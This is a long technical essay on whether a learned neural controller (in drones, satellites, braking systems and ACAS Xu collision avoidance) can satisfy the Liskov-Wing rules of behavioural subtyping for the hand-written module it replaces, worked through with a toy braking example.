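# Can a learned controller count as a behavioural subtype of the hand-written module it replaces?

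## What is being replaced, and what a specification says

Behavioural subtyping is a test of whether one software component may stand in for another. In the best-known version, from Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing's *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), a replacement passes if it has every property that can be proved from the old component's specification. Liskov and Wing had object-oriented programs in mind, where people write both components. Engineers now also replace hand-written control modules, such as the part of a drone's autopilot that sets the motor speeds, with trained neural networks.

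Suppose a team designed a system module by module. Whoever wrote the route planner never read the brake controller's code, only its specification (or contract), which states what the module may assume about its inputs and what it must deliver when those assumptions hold. Later, someone replaces the brake controller's code with a trained network but keeps the specification and everything the rest of the team built on it. Can the network count as a behavioural subtype of the module it replaces, so that nobody has to revisit the other modules?

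This way of designing systems rests on information hiding, an idea David Parnas published in 1972. *A Calculus of Inheritance* (2026) summarizes it as each module hiding a design decision from the others behind its interface. Specifications make this workable. Kästner (2025) explains in *Machine Learning in Production* that they let teams divide the work, test each part alone and use a component without seeing its source code. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) recall in *Specifications* that a door from one early Ford Model K would not fit another without adjustment. They say that engineers now build cars, computers and conventional software from replaceable parts, and they credit this largely to specifications, which describe what each part should do.

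Learned components often come with no such description. Kästner's example is a function that turns an audio file into text. A tester cannot use its documentation, "Return the text spoken within the audio file", to tell correct results from incorrect ones, and Kästner remarks that people turn to machine learning precisely where they do not know how to specify the function. When a network replaces an existing control module, some account of what the module does already exists because other people's work depends on it, though these accounts vary a good deal in completeness.

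### Controllers, hand-written and learned

A controller repeatedly reads measurements of a physical system and issues commands to it. InnoCube, a small satellite launched into orbit in January 2025, runs its controller once a second to hold its orientation. The hand-written version multiplies the pointing error by one constant and the rate of rotation by another, then combines the results into a command for the reaction wheels, the spinning masses that turn the satellite. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers tuned these constants, 670 and 2,500, by hand with the help of a simulation. The controller module in the satellite's software can host several algorithms, so Djebko and colleagues could upload a trained network to do the same job in orbit. In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced that a network had steered another satellite's orientation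 within a single orbit and without human intervention (AFRL, 2026). For aircraft collision avoidance, researchers have proposed replacing large decision tables with networks.

A learned controller, or neural policy, is a trained neural network that maps observations to control commands. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights come from training and are not written by hand. In reinforcement learning, which both satellite teams used, the network issues commands in a simulator and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise a numerical score, the reward. If the weights then stay fixed,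 the network is an ordinary function that always gives the same output for the same input.

Such networks can be small. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, built one for PX4, an open-source drone autopilot. It takes 15 numbers (position error, orientation, linear and angular velocity), runs them through layers of 64 and 32 ReLU units, and returns four motor commands. It has a little over 3,100 weights, and one evaluation takes about 93 microseconds on the drone's microcontroller. The network replaces the chain of classical controllers for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, as well as the step that divides the effort among the motors. PX4's *Neural Network Control* page now lists two neural modules for multirotor drones, both experimental.

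*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) mentions two practical reasons for engineers to replace a hand-written controller with a neural network. A large enough network can represent very complicated control laws, and evaluating it takes little computation compared with the optimisation that some older controllers carry out at every step.

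The swap in PX4 is mechanically easy because its modules exchange messages. As PX4's *Neural Networks* page explains, the new module subscribes to messages at one point in the flow and publishes its results at a later one, and the developer switches off the module that used to publish them. A matching message format ensures that the parts connect, but not that the new module behaves like the old one. Liskov and Wing illustrate this with a stack and a queue, two containers whose "put" and "get" operations have the same form. A type checker would accept either in place of the other, yet a program that expects the most recent item back first will go wrong if it receives a queue.

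Behaviour is harder to specify for a controller than for a container, because a controller forms a closed loop with the physical system, so its outputs affect its later inputs. In the notation of *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), the policy π picks an action a_t = π(x_t) in state x_t, and the physics f produces the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t). A replacement that issues slightly different commands can therefore carry the system into states it never reached under the old controller.

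### Preconditions and postconditions

A contract consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is what the caller must make sure is true when it calls the module. If it is, the postcondition is what must be true of the module's output and the resulting state, and whoever wrote or trained the module is responsible for that. Liskov and Wing write these as "requires" and "ensures" clauses. For example, the "put" operation on a bag of limited capacity requires that the bag is not full, and ensures that the new element is added and the capacity stays the same.

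The contract is a logical implication: if the precondition holds when the module is called, the postcondition holds when the call ends. If the precondition does not hold, the implementation is "free to do anything", according to the teaching notes of MIT's software construction course, including returning arbitrary results or never finishing.

Many different programs can satisfy one contract. *Designing Specifications* (2026), a reading from the same MIT course, uses two functions that look for a value in a list, one searching from the front and the other from the back. The contract requires that the value occurs in the list and ensures that the function returns a position where it occurs. Given the list 5, 7, 5 and the value 5, one function returns the first position and the other the last. Both results are correct, because the contract doesn't promise the first position. If the value is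 missing, one function returns the length of the list and the other −1. Neither breaks the contract, because the precondition excludes that call. The reading describes a specification as a region in the space of all possible implementations. An implementer can choose any program in that region without breaking callers that rely only on the contract, and the definition of the region doesn't depend on whether the implementer is a programmer or a training algorithm.

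### A braking module

A toy example is small enough to check on paper. A braking module takes the gap d to an obstacle ahead, in metres, and returns a brake command b, where 0 means no braking and 1 means full braking. Its contract is:

- requires: 0 ≤ d ≤ 100
- ensures: 0 ≤ b ≤ 1, and b ≥ 0.5 whenever d ≤ 20

The hand-written version brakes fully at zero gap and eases off in a straight line, with a clip that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

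h(d) = max(0, min(1, 1 − 0.02d))

The learned version is a network with two ReLU units. One has the output ReLU(d), the other ReLU(d − 50), and the final layer weights them and adds a constant:

g(d) = 1 − 0.02·ReLU(d) + 0.03·ReLU(d − 50)

A real network would have thousands of weights, set by training. At d = 100 the sum is 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the other values are calculated the same way.

| Gap d (m) | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
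|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written h(d) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned g(d) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

### Imitation, conformity and system safety

Calling a network a good replacement for h could mean that it behaves like the old code (imitation), that it meets the old specification (conformity), or that the car stays safe with it (system safety). These claims need different evidence.

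Imitation compares two pieces of code. It holds for a tolerance ε if |g(d) − h(d)| ≤ ε for every d in the range of interest. In the table, the two versions differ by 0.5 at d = 100, so imitation fails over the range from 0 to 100 for any tolerance below 0.5.

Imitating the old controller can preserve its guarantees if it was designed to tolerate small copying errors. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) study model predictive control, in which the controller plans a few steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. This takes a lot of computation, so they train a network to copy the controller's commands to within ε. If L bounds how strongly a change in the command can shift the next state, the copying error shifts that state by at most L·ε. They treat this shift as a disturbance and design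 the original controller to withstand it by making it plan against tighter limits than the real ones. The network then inherits the original's guarantees of stability and of staying within the real limits. But the argument requires access to the old controller's commands and a margin for error built into that controller, and a module's specification provides neither.

Conformity requires only that, for every d with 0 ≤ d ≤ 100, the output g(d) lies between 0 and 1 and is at least 0.5 when d ≤ 20. It does not depend on the old code, h. Imitation and conformity can therefore each hold without the other. A network that returned 1.01 at d = 0 and otherwise agreed with h would imitate it to within 0.01 everywhere but break the contract. A module that returned 1 for every gap would meet the contract, yet differ from h by the largest possible amount at every gap of 50 metres or more.

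System safety is a claim about the closed loop, so it depends on the physics as much as on the controller. One common definition, used in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, is that the system, started from any permitted state, never enters a given set of unsafe states. *Closing the Loop* (2026) also requires the system to reach a goal, but its definition covers only a fixed number of time steps.

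The braking contract does not mention speed, for instance. A module that returns 0 beyond 20 metres and 0.5 within 20 metres satisfies the contract. But if half braking slows the car by 4 metres per second each second, a car that reaches the 20-metre mark at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle. The car's designer needed a further assumption, perhaps a speed limit, that is not in the contract.

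Conformity and system safety do connect, and Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, show how. Their running example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. For the original, hand-written controller there was already a theorem: if the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road. Daggitt and colleagues replace the controller with a network N and keep the safety property, which they call Φ. They then split the proof in two:

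ψ(N), and for every f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Here ψ is the controller's specification, S is the conventional software around the controller, and W is a model of the physical world. For the car, ψ takes the form of a contract. If the current sensor reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁ are both within 3.25 of the centre of the road, the controller's output plus 2x₀ − x₁ must be within 1.25 of zero.

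The right-hand part is stated "for every f" and does not refer to the network, so it holds for any f that meets ψ, whether hand-written or trained. An engineer who has proved it once can change controllers and need only prove ψ for the new one.

Daggitt and colleagues derive ψ from the safety property they want to prove. Someone replacing a module in an existing system has to take ψ as it stands from the old module's contract, and the network is a behavioural subtype if it conforms to that contract. Whether conformity is enough to keep the whole system safe depends on how the original designers argued for its safety. If they relied only on the contract, their argument applies to the network just as it did to the old code. If they also relied on something the old code did but the contract didn't require, such as h starting to brake at 50 metres when the contract requires no braking until 20,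 the system can fail even if the network conforms fully.

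## Checking a learned controller against the Liskov-Wing rules

The braking module is a single function, so an engineer can judge its replacement by one precondition and one postcondition. Liskov and Wing wrote their definition for objects, which offer several operations (methods) and keep data from one call to the next. Many control modules are like this, storing the last command or a running average and offering a reset or a status report besides the command itself. An engineer needs the full definition to judge a network that replaces such a module.

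### The 1994 definition

Under Liskov and Wing's Subtype Requirement, if S is a subtype of T, any property that can be proved about objects of type T should also be true of objects of type S. These proofs use only T's specification, not its code. Leavens and Naumann (2015) later proved in *Behavioral Subtyping, Specification Inheritance, And Modular Reasoning* that, for a Java-like language, behavioural subtyping is necessary and sufficient for using only the supertype's specification to reason about calls.

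Some provable properties concern a particular program, such as what happens when it calls a certain method. Invariants and history properties hold whatever program uses the object. An invariant is true in every state, for example that a bag never holds more elements than its bound. A history property relates an earlier state to a later one, for example that the bag's bound never changes. Liskov and Wing add a clause for each of these two kinds to a type's specification, next to the preconditions and postconditions of its methods. The clause for history properties is called the history constraint.

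The new type may store its data in a different form. An abstraction function A therefore translates each legal value of the new type into a value of the old type, and a renaming map pairs up the methods. S is a subtype of T if all of these rules hold:

| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Invariant | new invariant ⇒ old invariant |
| Signature | the new method takes the same number of arguments, accepts every argument type the old one accepted, and returns only results of the old result type |
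| Exception | the new method signals no exception that the old one did not |
| Precondition | old precondition ⇒ new precondition |
| Postcondition | new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition |
| Constraint | new constraint ⇒ old constraint, for every pair of an earlier and a later state |

Wherever an old condition mentions the object's value, A supplies the translation.

The precondition rule requires the old module's precondition to imply the learned controller's, because the caller has checked only the old one before the call. The postcondition rule requires the reverse implication, from the controller's postcondition to the old module's, because the caller relies on the old postcondition after the call.

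Liskov and Wing credit Bertrand Meyer (1988) and Pierre America (1991) with similar rules for preconditions and postconditions. They added rules for history properties and for methods that only the new type has. The earlier rules would let an ordinary set of integers replace a "fat set", which has an insert method but no delete method. Someone who uses a fat set can count on an element staying in it, but an ordinary set's delete method can remove it.

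### A stack in place of a bag

In Liskov and Wing's main example, a stack replaces a bag. A bag's value is an unordered collection of integers and a bound on its size. The "put" method adds an element. The "get" method removes and returns an element, but the specification leaves open which one. A stack's value is a sequence and a limit. "Push" adds an element at the end, and "pop" removes and returns the last one.

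The abstraction function drops the order of the stack's elements. It maps a stack with the sequence 3, 8, 4 and limit 10 to a bag with the elements 3, 4 and 8 and bound 10. A stack with the sequence 8, 4, 3 and the same limit maps to the same bag, which the definition permits.

The precondition rule holds for "put" and "push" if "push" can run whenever the bag holds fewer elements than its bound. The stack's sequence has as many elements as the bag, and its limit equals the bound, so the sequence is then shorter than its limit, which is all that "push" requires. The postcondition rule can be checked by calling "get" and "pop" on the stack 3, 8, 4. "Get" may return any of the three numbers, and "pop" must return 4, so a caller who can handle any element can handle the result. The reverse replacement fails because a bag might return 3 to a caller who expects the most recent element.

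A subtype may thus fix a choice that the supertype left open. A queue, which returns the oldest element instead, could also be a subtype of bag. The braking contract also leaves the choice of command partly open. It allows any command from 0 to 1 at a gap of 50 metres, and any command from 0.5 to 1 at 10 metres. If it had required b = h(d), only a network with exactly the same outputs as h could pass.

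Specifications can be too strict by accident. Leavens (2006), in *JML's Rich, Inherited Specifications for Behavioral Subtypes*, gives the example of an equality test that must return "true" exactly when two objects have the same gender, so no subtype could also compare ages. Leavens loosens the contract so that "true" still implies equal gender, but "false" is always allowed.

The stack also has a method that bags lack, "swap_top", which replaces the last element. A program written only for bags will never call it, but the method can still affect that program when several users share an object, a case Liskov and Wing consider. For example, one user sets up a directory of bags and another adds a stack to it. Both then work with the same object, and the first user will see the effects of the second user's calls to "swap_top". These calls are acceptable because the bag's history constraint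 covers only the bound, which they leave unchanged.

The 1994 paper also gives a second definition, which requires an extension map instead of the constraint clause. The map explains each extra method as a program built from the old ones. "Swap_top", for instance, amounts to "pop" followed by "push". An extra method explained this way cannot cause any change that the old methods could not. Liskov and Wing preferred explicit constraints because they considered them simpler, and their 1999 paper, *Behavioral Subtyping Using Invariants and Constraints*, kept only the constraint-based definition.

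### Writing a specification for the network

All these rules compare two specifications, and training produces only weights. Somebody has to write the network's specification before the comparison can start. If the weights stay fixed, there is always a strongest choice:

- requires: true
- ensures: b = g(d)

The precondition "true" admits every input, and the postcondition fixes the output exactly. Every correct statement about the network's outputs follows from these two lines. They are exact, which is all the rules require, but they are nearly useless as documentation because nobody can tell from thousands of weights how a car will brake.

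The braking network stores nothing between calls, and the braking contract mentions no stored data, so the abstraction function has nothing to map and the invariant and constraint rules hold trivially. Replacing a module that has other methods, such as a reset and a status report, takes more work because a subtype must provide all of them. A network computes only commands, so an engineer would have to write the other methods by hand and specify the network and those methods together.

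Whether g passes the signature rule depends on how much the old interface puts into its types. *A better explanation of the Liskov Substitution Principle* points out that types and contracts can express the same condition. Instead of requiring x ≥ 4, a method could take an argument of the type "at least four". Suppose the old brake module's result type was "number from 0 to 1". The last layer of g can produce any real number, so g would fail the signature rule. If the result type was "number" and the postcondition stated the range, g would pass the signature rule, but its output range would still have to be checked against the postcondition.

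The arithmetic of g signals no exceptions, so it adds no new ones and satisfies the exception rule. But an old contract may require an exception, as in Liskov and Wing's variant of "get", whose postcondition requires it to signal "empty" when the bag is empty. If the old brake module had to signal a fault for negative readings, a network that returned an ordinary command instead would pass the exception rule but fail the postcondition rule.

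The precondition rule is the easiest for a network to satisfy. A network computes an output for any numeric input of the right shape, so its precondition can be "true", which any precondition of the hand-written module implies. Satisfying the rule does not guarantee that the output is good.

An engineer who trained g only on gaps from 5 to 80 metres might prefer to write that range into the precondition. The warning would be sensible, but the replacement would then fail the subtype check, because a gap of 90 metres was legal under the old contract and would be illegal under the new one. Liskov and Wing reject a small bag with bound 20 as a subtype of a large bag with bound 2³² for the same reason, since a caller may add a twenty-first element to the large bag but not to the small one. If the precondition is "true", someone has to find out whether the network satisfies the postcondition at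 90 metres.

### Strict and relaxed postcondition rules

The 1994 postcondition rule does not include preconditions, so it requires the braking network's b = g(d) to imply the old postcondition for every gap d. The old postcondition caps b at 1. Beyond 50 metres, g(d) equals 0.01·(d − 50), so the network fails the rule at every gap above 150 metres. At d = 200, for example, it returns 1.5.

A caller that respects the contract will never encounter this, because the old precondition excludes gaps above 100 metres. *Reframing the Liskov Substitution Principle through the Lens of Testing* (Baniassad and Summers, 2021) describes the same problem in teaching. In its example, the old method requires 5 ≤ i ≤ 10 and ensures a result from 0 to 5. The new method has the same precondition and ensures that the result is i − 5. The new result falls in the old range for every legal input, but the method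 fails the strict rule because "result = i − 5" does not by itself imply "result from 0 to 5".

Baniassad and Summers discuss two looser versions. They trace the loosest to work by Leavens and his co-author Krishna Kishore Dhara, who published *Forcing Behavioral Subtyping through Specification Inheritance* (Dhara and Leavens, 1996). Liskov herself refined the rule in this style in a later textbook with John Guttag. The three versions treat the braking network differently:

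| Version | What must hold | Braking network |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition | fails at d = 200 |
| Intermediate | new precondition and new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition | fails if the new precondition is "true", passes if it is 0 ≤ d ≤ 100 |
| Relaxed | old precondition and new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition | passes |

The relaxed result is easy to confirm by hand. g falls in a straight line from 1 at 0 metres to 0 at 50 metres, then rises to 0.5 at 100 metres. It therefore stays between 0 and 1 over the whole legal range, and is at least 0.6 up to 20 metres. A network with thousands of units needs verification software for this step.

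There is a good argument that the relaxed rule is correct, not just more lenient. In *An Illustrated Guide to the Model Theory of Supertype Abstraction*, Leavens and Naumann define a new specification as refining an old one if every program that correctly implements the new one also correctly implements the old one. Leavens's 2006 paper states a theorem that, for methods, refinement holds if and only if the precondition rule and the relaxed postcondition rule both hold. The strict rule therefore rejects some genuine refinements.

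Leavens illustrates this with a method that sets an animal's age. The old contract covers arguments from 0 to 150 and requires the age to equal the argument afterwards. The new contract also covers negative arguments, for which it requires the age to stay unchanged. For the argument −1, "the age stays unchanged" does not imply "the age equals −1", so the strict rule rejects a change that can only help. The rule could likewise reject a brake controller that adds sensible handling for a sensor's error code of −1.

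For a fixed network, substituting g(d) for b also reduces the relaxed rule to the condition that g(d) meets the old postcondition for every d from 0 to 100, which is conformity. So for a module without memory, the network is a behavioural subtype exactly when it conforms to the old contract.

Whether the strict rule holds, by contrast, depends on which specification the engineer chose to write. Suppose the engineer drops "b = g(d)" and gives the network the old contract as its specification. Then even the strict rule holds, because the old postcondition implies itself. The engineer still has to show that the network satisfies this specification, which is again a question of conformity.

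The Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for writing specifications into Java programs, makes this the normal procedure. According to JML's *Specification Inheritance*, a method has to obey the specifications of all the methods it overrides. Leavens explains how JML joins an inherited specification to a new one. A call is legal if either precondition holds, and for each precondition that holds at the start, the matching postcondition must hold at the end. For the braking network this gives:

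- requires: true
- ensures: b = g(d); and if 0 ≤ d ≤ 100, then 0 ≤ b ≤ 1, and b ≥ 0.5 whenever d ≤ 20

The joined specification refines the old one by construction, but a network that violates the old specification can't satisfy the joined one. For example, if g(10) were 0.3, the postcondition would require b to equal 0.3 and to be at least 0.5, which no program could satisfy.

An engineer may still want the strict rule, because sensors sometimes give readings that the contract excludes. The hand-written h passes the strict rule because its clip keeps every result between 0 and 1, and g would pass too with the same clip. At 200 metres the clipped network would brake fully and unnecessarily, but it would send a command that the brakes can carry out.

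### Relations and tests

A postcondition relates each input to the outputs allowed for that input, so comparing the range of outputs before and after the replacement is not enough to check it. Baniassad and Summers warn against this mistake, which they see in students and attribute to the simple examples that teachers use. In their example, a method must increase a stored number. A version that does nothing can leave the same set of possible numbers, but it breaks the contract at every call. Similarly, a brake module that returned d/100 would produce commands from 0 to 1, just as h does, but would return 0.1 when the obstacle is 10 metres away.

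Baniassad and Summers propose teaching the whole principle through tests: a subtype must pass all of its supertype's black-box tests, which rely only on the specification. Someone replacing a controller can reuse these tests. But the old test suite may also contain tests based on the old code. A test that expects b = 0 at 100 metres would fail the network for returning 0.5, which the contract allows. Before counting that as a violation, an engineer has to check whether the expected value comes from the contract or only from h. A network that passes every test may still fail on an untested input, as Baniassad and Summers acknowledge.

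### History constraints

A history constraint applies to any two states of the same object, one earlier and one later, however far apart. The bag's constraint requires its bound to be the same in both states, and the fat set's requires every element of the earlier set to be in the later one too.

*A better explanation of the Liskov Substitution Principle* gives an example of what goes wrong without such a rule. A counter stores a value and a limit, and it wraps around when an addition takes the value to the limit. An "evil" version raises the limit by the same amount at every addition. Its value always stays below the current limit, so the invariant holds, but the counter never wraps around. A controller could fail in the same way if it stored its own maximum command and raised it slightly at each call. Every command would stay within the current maximum, but after enough calls the maximum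 would be too high to restrict the commands.

Control engineers often want to limit how quickly a command changes, for example to 0.1 per step. This looks like a history constraint because it compares two states, but as a history constraint it would be far too strong. Suppose the brake command goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2. Each step respects the limit, but the first and third commands differ by 0.2. Applied to all pairs, the rule would hold the command within 0.1 of every earlier command for as long as the system runs. The limit has to go into the postcondition, which compares the state just before a call with the state just after it:

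|b_after − b_before| ≤ 0.1

To establish a constraint, Liskov and Wing check that the relation holds across each method that changes the object, then conclude that it holds between all earlier and later states. This conclusion follows only if the relation is transitive, meaning that if it holds from one state to a second and from the second to a third, it also holds from the first to the third. "The bound is the same" and "the set has lost nothing" are transitive, but the rate limit "the command moved by at most 0.1" is not, because small moves can add up. Leavens describes history constraints in JML as monotonic relationships that must hold after every method call. A tool that compares only the states before and after each call would accept the rate limit as a constraint, and a reader who applied it to states many calls apart would wrongly conclude that the command had moved by at most 0.1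 between them.

Moving the limit into the postcondition can expose a missing precondition. Both h and g change by at most 0.02 per metre, so they respect the limit as long as the gap changes by no more than 5 metres between calls. If another car cuts in and the gap drops from 50 metres to 10, both jump from 0 to 0.8. No other controller could obey the limit either, because the contract requires at least 0.5 at 10 metres and the limit allows a change of at most 0.1 between calls. The contract needs a further precondition on how far the gap can change between calls.

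A network's open precondition, which lets it accept any input, has been harmless so far but can cause trouble once an object stores data. Liskov and Wing describe a window on a screen whose "move" method accepts only movements to the northeast, so a user could infer that the window never moves back. A replacement that accepts movements in any direction passes the precondition rule and handles every old call correctly. But if two users share the window, one can now move it southwest while the other still relies on it never moving back. A learned module for opening a valve would have the same flaw if the old module accepted only positive increments and the network accepts any number.

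Under the definition with explicit constraints, the specification has to state that the window moves only northeast, and the replacement then fails the constraint rule. If the specification omits this, users are not entitled to rely on it. The definition with the extension map rules out the replacement for a different reason: it requires the old and new preconditions to be equal. An engineer could therefore give the network the precondition "true" only if the old module had it too.

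### Policies with memory

Some networks feed part of their output, known as the hidden state, back in at the next call, which lets them take earlier readings into account. The invariant rule and the abstraction function matter for such a policy because its command depends on stored data as well as on the current reading.

Memory can make a controller break its contract. Suppose a brake module smooths its gap readings by storing a number s, which starts at 0. At each call it replaces s with the average of s and the new reading, then returns max(0, 1 − 0.02s) as the brake command. After a reading of 100 metres, s is 50. If the next reading is 20 metres, s becomes 35 and the command is 0.3, but the contract requires at least 0.5 at 20 metres. Without the smoothing, the same formula returns 0.6, which meets the contract.

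For a policy with memory, an engineer must prove the postcondition for every legal input combined with every hidden state that can occur. The usual tool is an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state and that no permitted step leaves. In the example, s ≤ 30 would be enough, because a reading of at most 20 metres would then give a new s of at most 25 and a command of at least 0.5. But a single reading of 100 metres gives a new s of at least 50, so s ≤ 30 is not an inductive invariant. No other proof would work either, because the module can violate the postcondition.

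Illegal readings also matter more when the controller has memory. If g receives a gap of 200 metres, it returns one bad command, and the next call is unaffected. A network with memory might carry the effect into later calls with legal readings. If the network's specification has the precondition "true", the invariant must hold after every possible input, including those that the old contract excluded.

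If the old specification refers to the last command, as the rate limit does, the abstraction function A must also be able to recover that command from what the network stores. Many hidden states can correspond to the same command, just as many stacks correspond to the same bag. But if two different last commands can leave the network in the same hidden state, no such function exists. The simplest remedy is to store the last command next to the hidden state.

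A contract can refer to past inputs without requiring the network to store them. In the crosswind contract of Daggitt and colleagues, the network takes the previous sensor reading as a second input. The surrounding software stores that reading, so the network remains an ordinary function.

### Continued training

If training continues after the replacement, the weights are part of the object's state, and the training step is an extra method that changes the object, like "swap_top". The braking software never calls this method, but it shares the network with the training software, so the changes affect it. Liskov and Wing extended the earlier rules to cover this situation.

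Whether training may change the controller's commands depends on whether the old specification fixes the module's response to each gap. The braking contract permits any command within its limits at every call. It does not require the same gap to always produce the same command, so callers are not entitled to rely on that. Training may therefore change the commands, provided that every version of the weights satisfies the contract. Liskov and Wing give a comparable example in which a triple of numbers replaces an unchangeable pair. The third number may change because users of the pair never see it, but the first two may not. If the old specification required the response to each gap to stay the same, almost any useful training step would violate it.

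Checking each new version only against the previous one can miss gradual drift. Suppose g clips its output to between 0 and 1, and each training step lowers its constant term by 0.01. No command changes by more than 0.01 from one version to the next, but the command at 20 metres falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in ten steps, and the eleventh step breaks the contract. A history constraint that any two versions' responses to the same gap may differ by at most 0.05 would stop the drift after five steps.

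An engineer can meet the requirement in two ways. The first is to prove that every set of weights in some region satisfies the contract and then confine training to that region, which makes the region an inductive invariant. The second is to have the software check each new version in full before using it, and keep the old weights if the check fails. The second method requires no knowledge of how training works, but the software must repeat the proof at every update.

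The old module's tests offer little protection here because they never call the training step. Baniassad and Summers describe a similar case, in which a class counts calls and a subtype adds a method to reset the count. The subtype no longer keeps a true count, but it passes the inherited test because that test never calls the reset method. They conclude that a subtype with new methods needs new tests that check the old properties after calling those methods.

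### Safety properties only

Liskov and Wing restrict their definition to safety properties, which state that nothing bad happens. They exclude liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. Their example is that a bag will eventually be full.

This is a serious restriction for a controller, since people use controllers to get something done. A brake module that returns 1 for every gap passes every rule in the definition, but the car never moves. h releases the brakes when the gap exceeds 50 metres, so the car can move. The designers may have taken that for granted, but the contract doesn't guarantee it. Even if they had written "the car eventually arrives" into the specification, none of the rules would test for it. Whether the car arrives also depends on the engine, the road and the rest of the closed loop.

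A deadline makes part of this checkable, because a missed deadline can be observed at a definite moment. Suppose the contract also required the brakes to be fully off once the gap has stayed above 50 metres for 30 calls in a row. The specification would need a counter in the module's state, and the requirement would then be an ordinary postcondition. The hand-written h would meet it, since it returns 0 at every gap of 50 metres or more. The network g would fail, because at a steady gap of 100 metres it keeps braking at half strength indefinitely.

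## Deciding what counts as the module's specification

The braking module came with one short contract, so it was clear what the network had to satisfy. A real module may come with several documents that could serve as the contract, and a network can satisfy one and violate another. Aircraft collision avoidance has three candidates: the decision table that the network would replace, a control envelope that lists the safe commands in each state, and a short list of required properties.

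### The ACAS Xu table and the proposed networks

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing to succeed TCAS, the system on today's large airliners. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic takes seven inputs about an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" calls for no manoeuvre, and the other four are left and right turns, each either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

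The advisories come from a table that engineers compute in advance. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that it is the solution of a Markov decision process, a model in which each advisory leads to various next states with known probabilities. A near mid-air collision has a large cost and an alert a small one. An algorithm called dynamic programming then computes the expected total cost Q(s, a) of issuing advisory a in state s:

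Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities P, and the minimum is the cost of the best advisory a′ in each state. In flight, the software looks up the grid state nearest to the measured state and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank it by a factor of 180 by removing grid states where the costs change little, but the remaining 120 million states, with five costs each, still fill more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues aimed for less than 120 megabytes, so that the system could run on older avionics without anyone having to certify new hardware. Memory is still limited. The latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues,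 2026).

Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 weights. It fitted into 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They then divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Only one network runs for a given state, which made this version slightly faster than the table. Each network takes the other five inputs and returns five costs, and the 45 together need less than 3 megabytes.

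### The table as the contract

Christensen and colleagues describe a certification argument that treats the table as the formal specification. The contract then reads:

- requires: the state is within the system's operating range
- ensures: the advisory is the one in the table for the nearest grid state

This specification permits only one of the five advisories in each state, similar to a braking contract with the postcondition b = h(d). A network that differs from the table in even one state is therefore not a behavioural subtype.

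Such a contract rules out improvements along with errors. In one encounter that Julian and colleagues simulated, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision that the table did not. They attribute this to the network interpolating smoothly between grid states, while the table jumps from one to the next. Over 10 million encounters, near collisions were about equally frequent with the networks (1.45 per 10,000) and with the table (1.47), so the simulation does not show that the networks are safer. The earlier alert would break the contract even if they were.

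Someone who adopts the table as the specification still has to decide how much of it is binding. Checking every grid state establishes agreement only at those points, as Christensen and colleagues note, whereas an earlier project checked whole boxes of states. The contract could also cover all five costs or only the resulting advisory. The costs matter because ACAS Xu averages them over several possible states when sensor readings are uncertain, and combines them across intruders when there is more than one. The operational software also adjusts the costs after looking them up, so the raw table does not fully determine what the aircraft does. The 2-gigabyte table itself approximates a much larger one, so it might fail a strict comparison with the original.

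### A control envelope as the contract

A control envelope lists every command allowed in each state and lets the controller choose any of them. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, derived one for the vertical version of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend. They define a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

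The envelope for a climb advisory is based on the lowest path that obeys it. On this path, the aircraft accelerates upwards at the minimum required rate until it reaches the minimum required climb speed, then continues at that speed. Every other path that obeys the advisory lies above this one. If the intruder is always more than 500 feet to the side of the lowest path or more than 100 feet below it, a pilot who obeys the advisory cannot hit it, and the envelope allows the advisory. A looser version also allows an advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, provided that a later advisory can still correct it.

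The envelope excludes advisories that could end in a near collision, assuming the intruder flies straight and the pilot responds within a set delay. It also excludes some harmless ones, since Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they are necessary. But it allows any number of pointless alerts, so a module that told the pilot to climb on every quiet flight would conform as long as each climb was safe.

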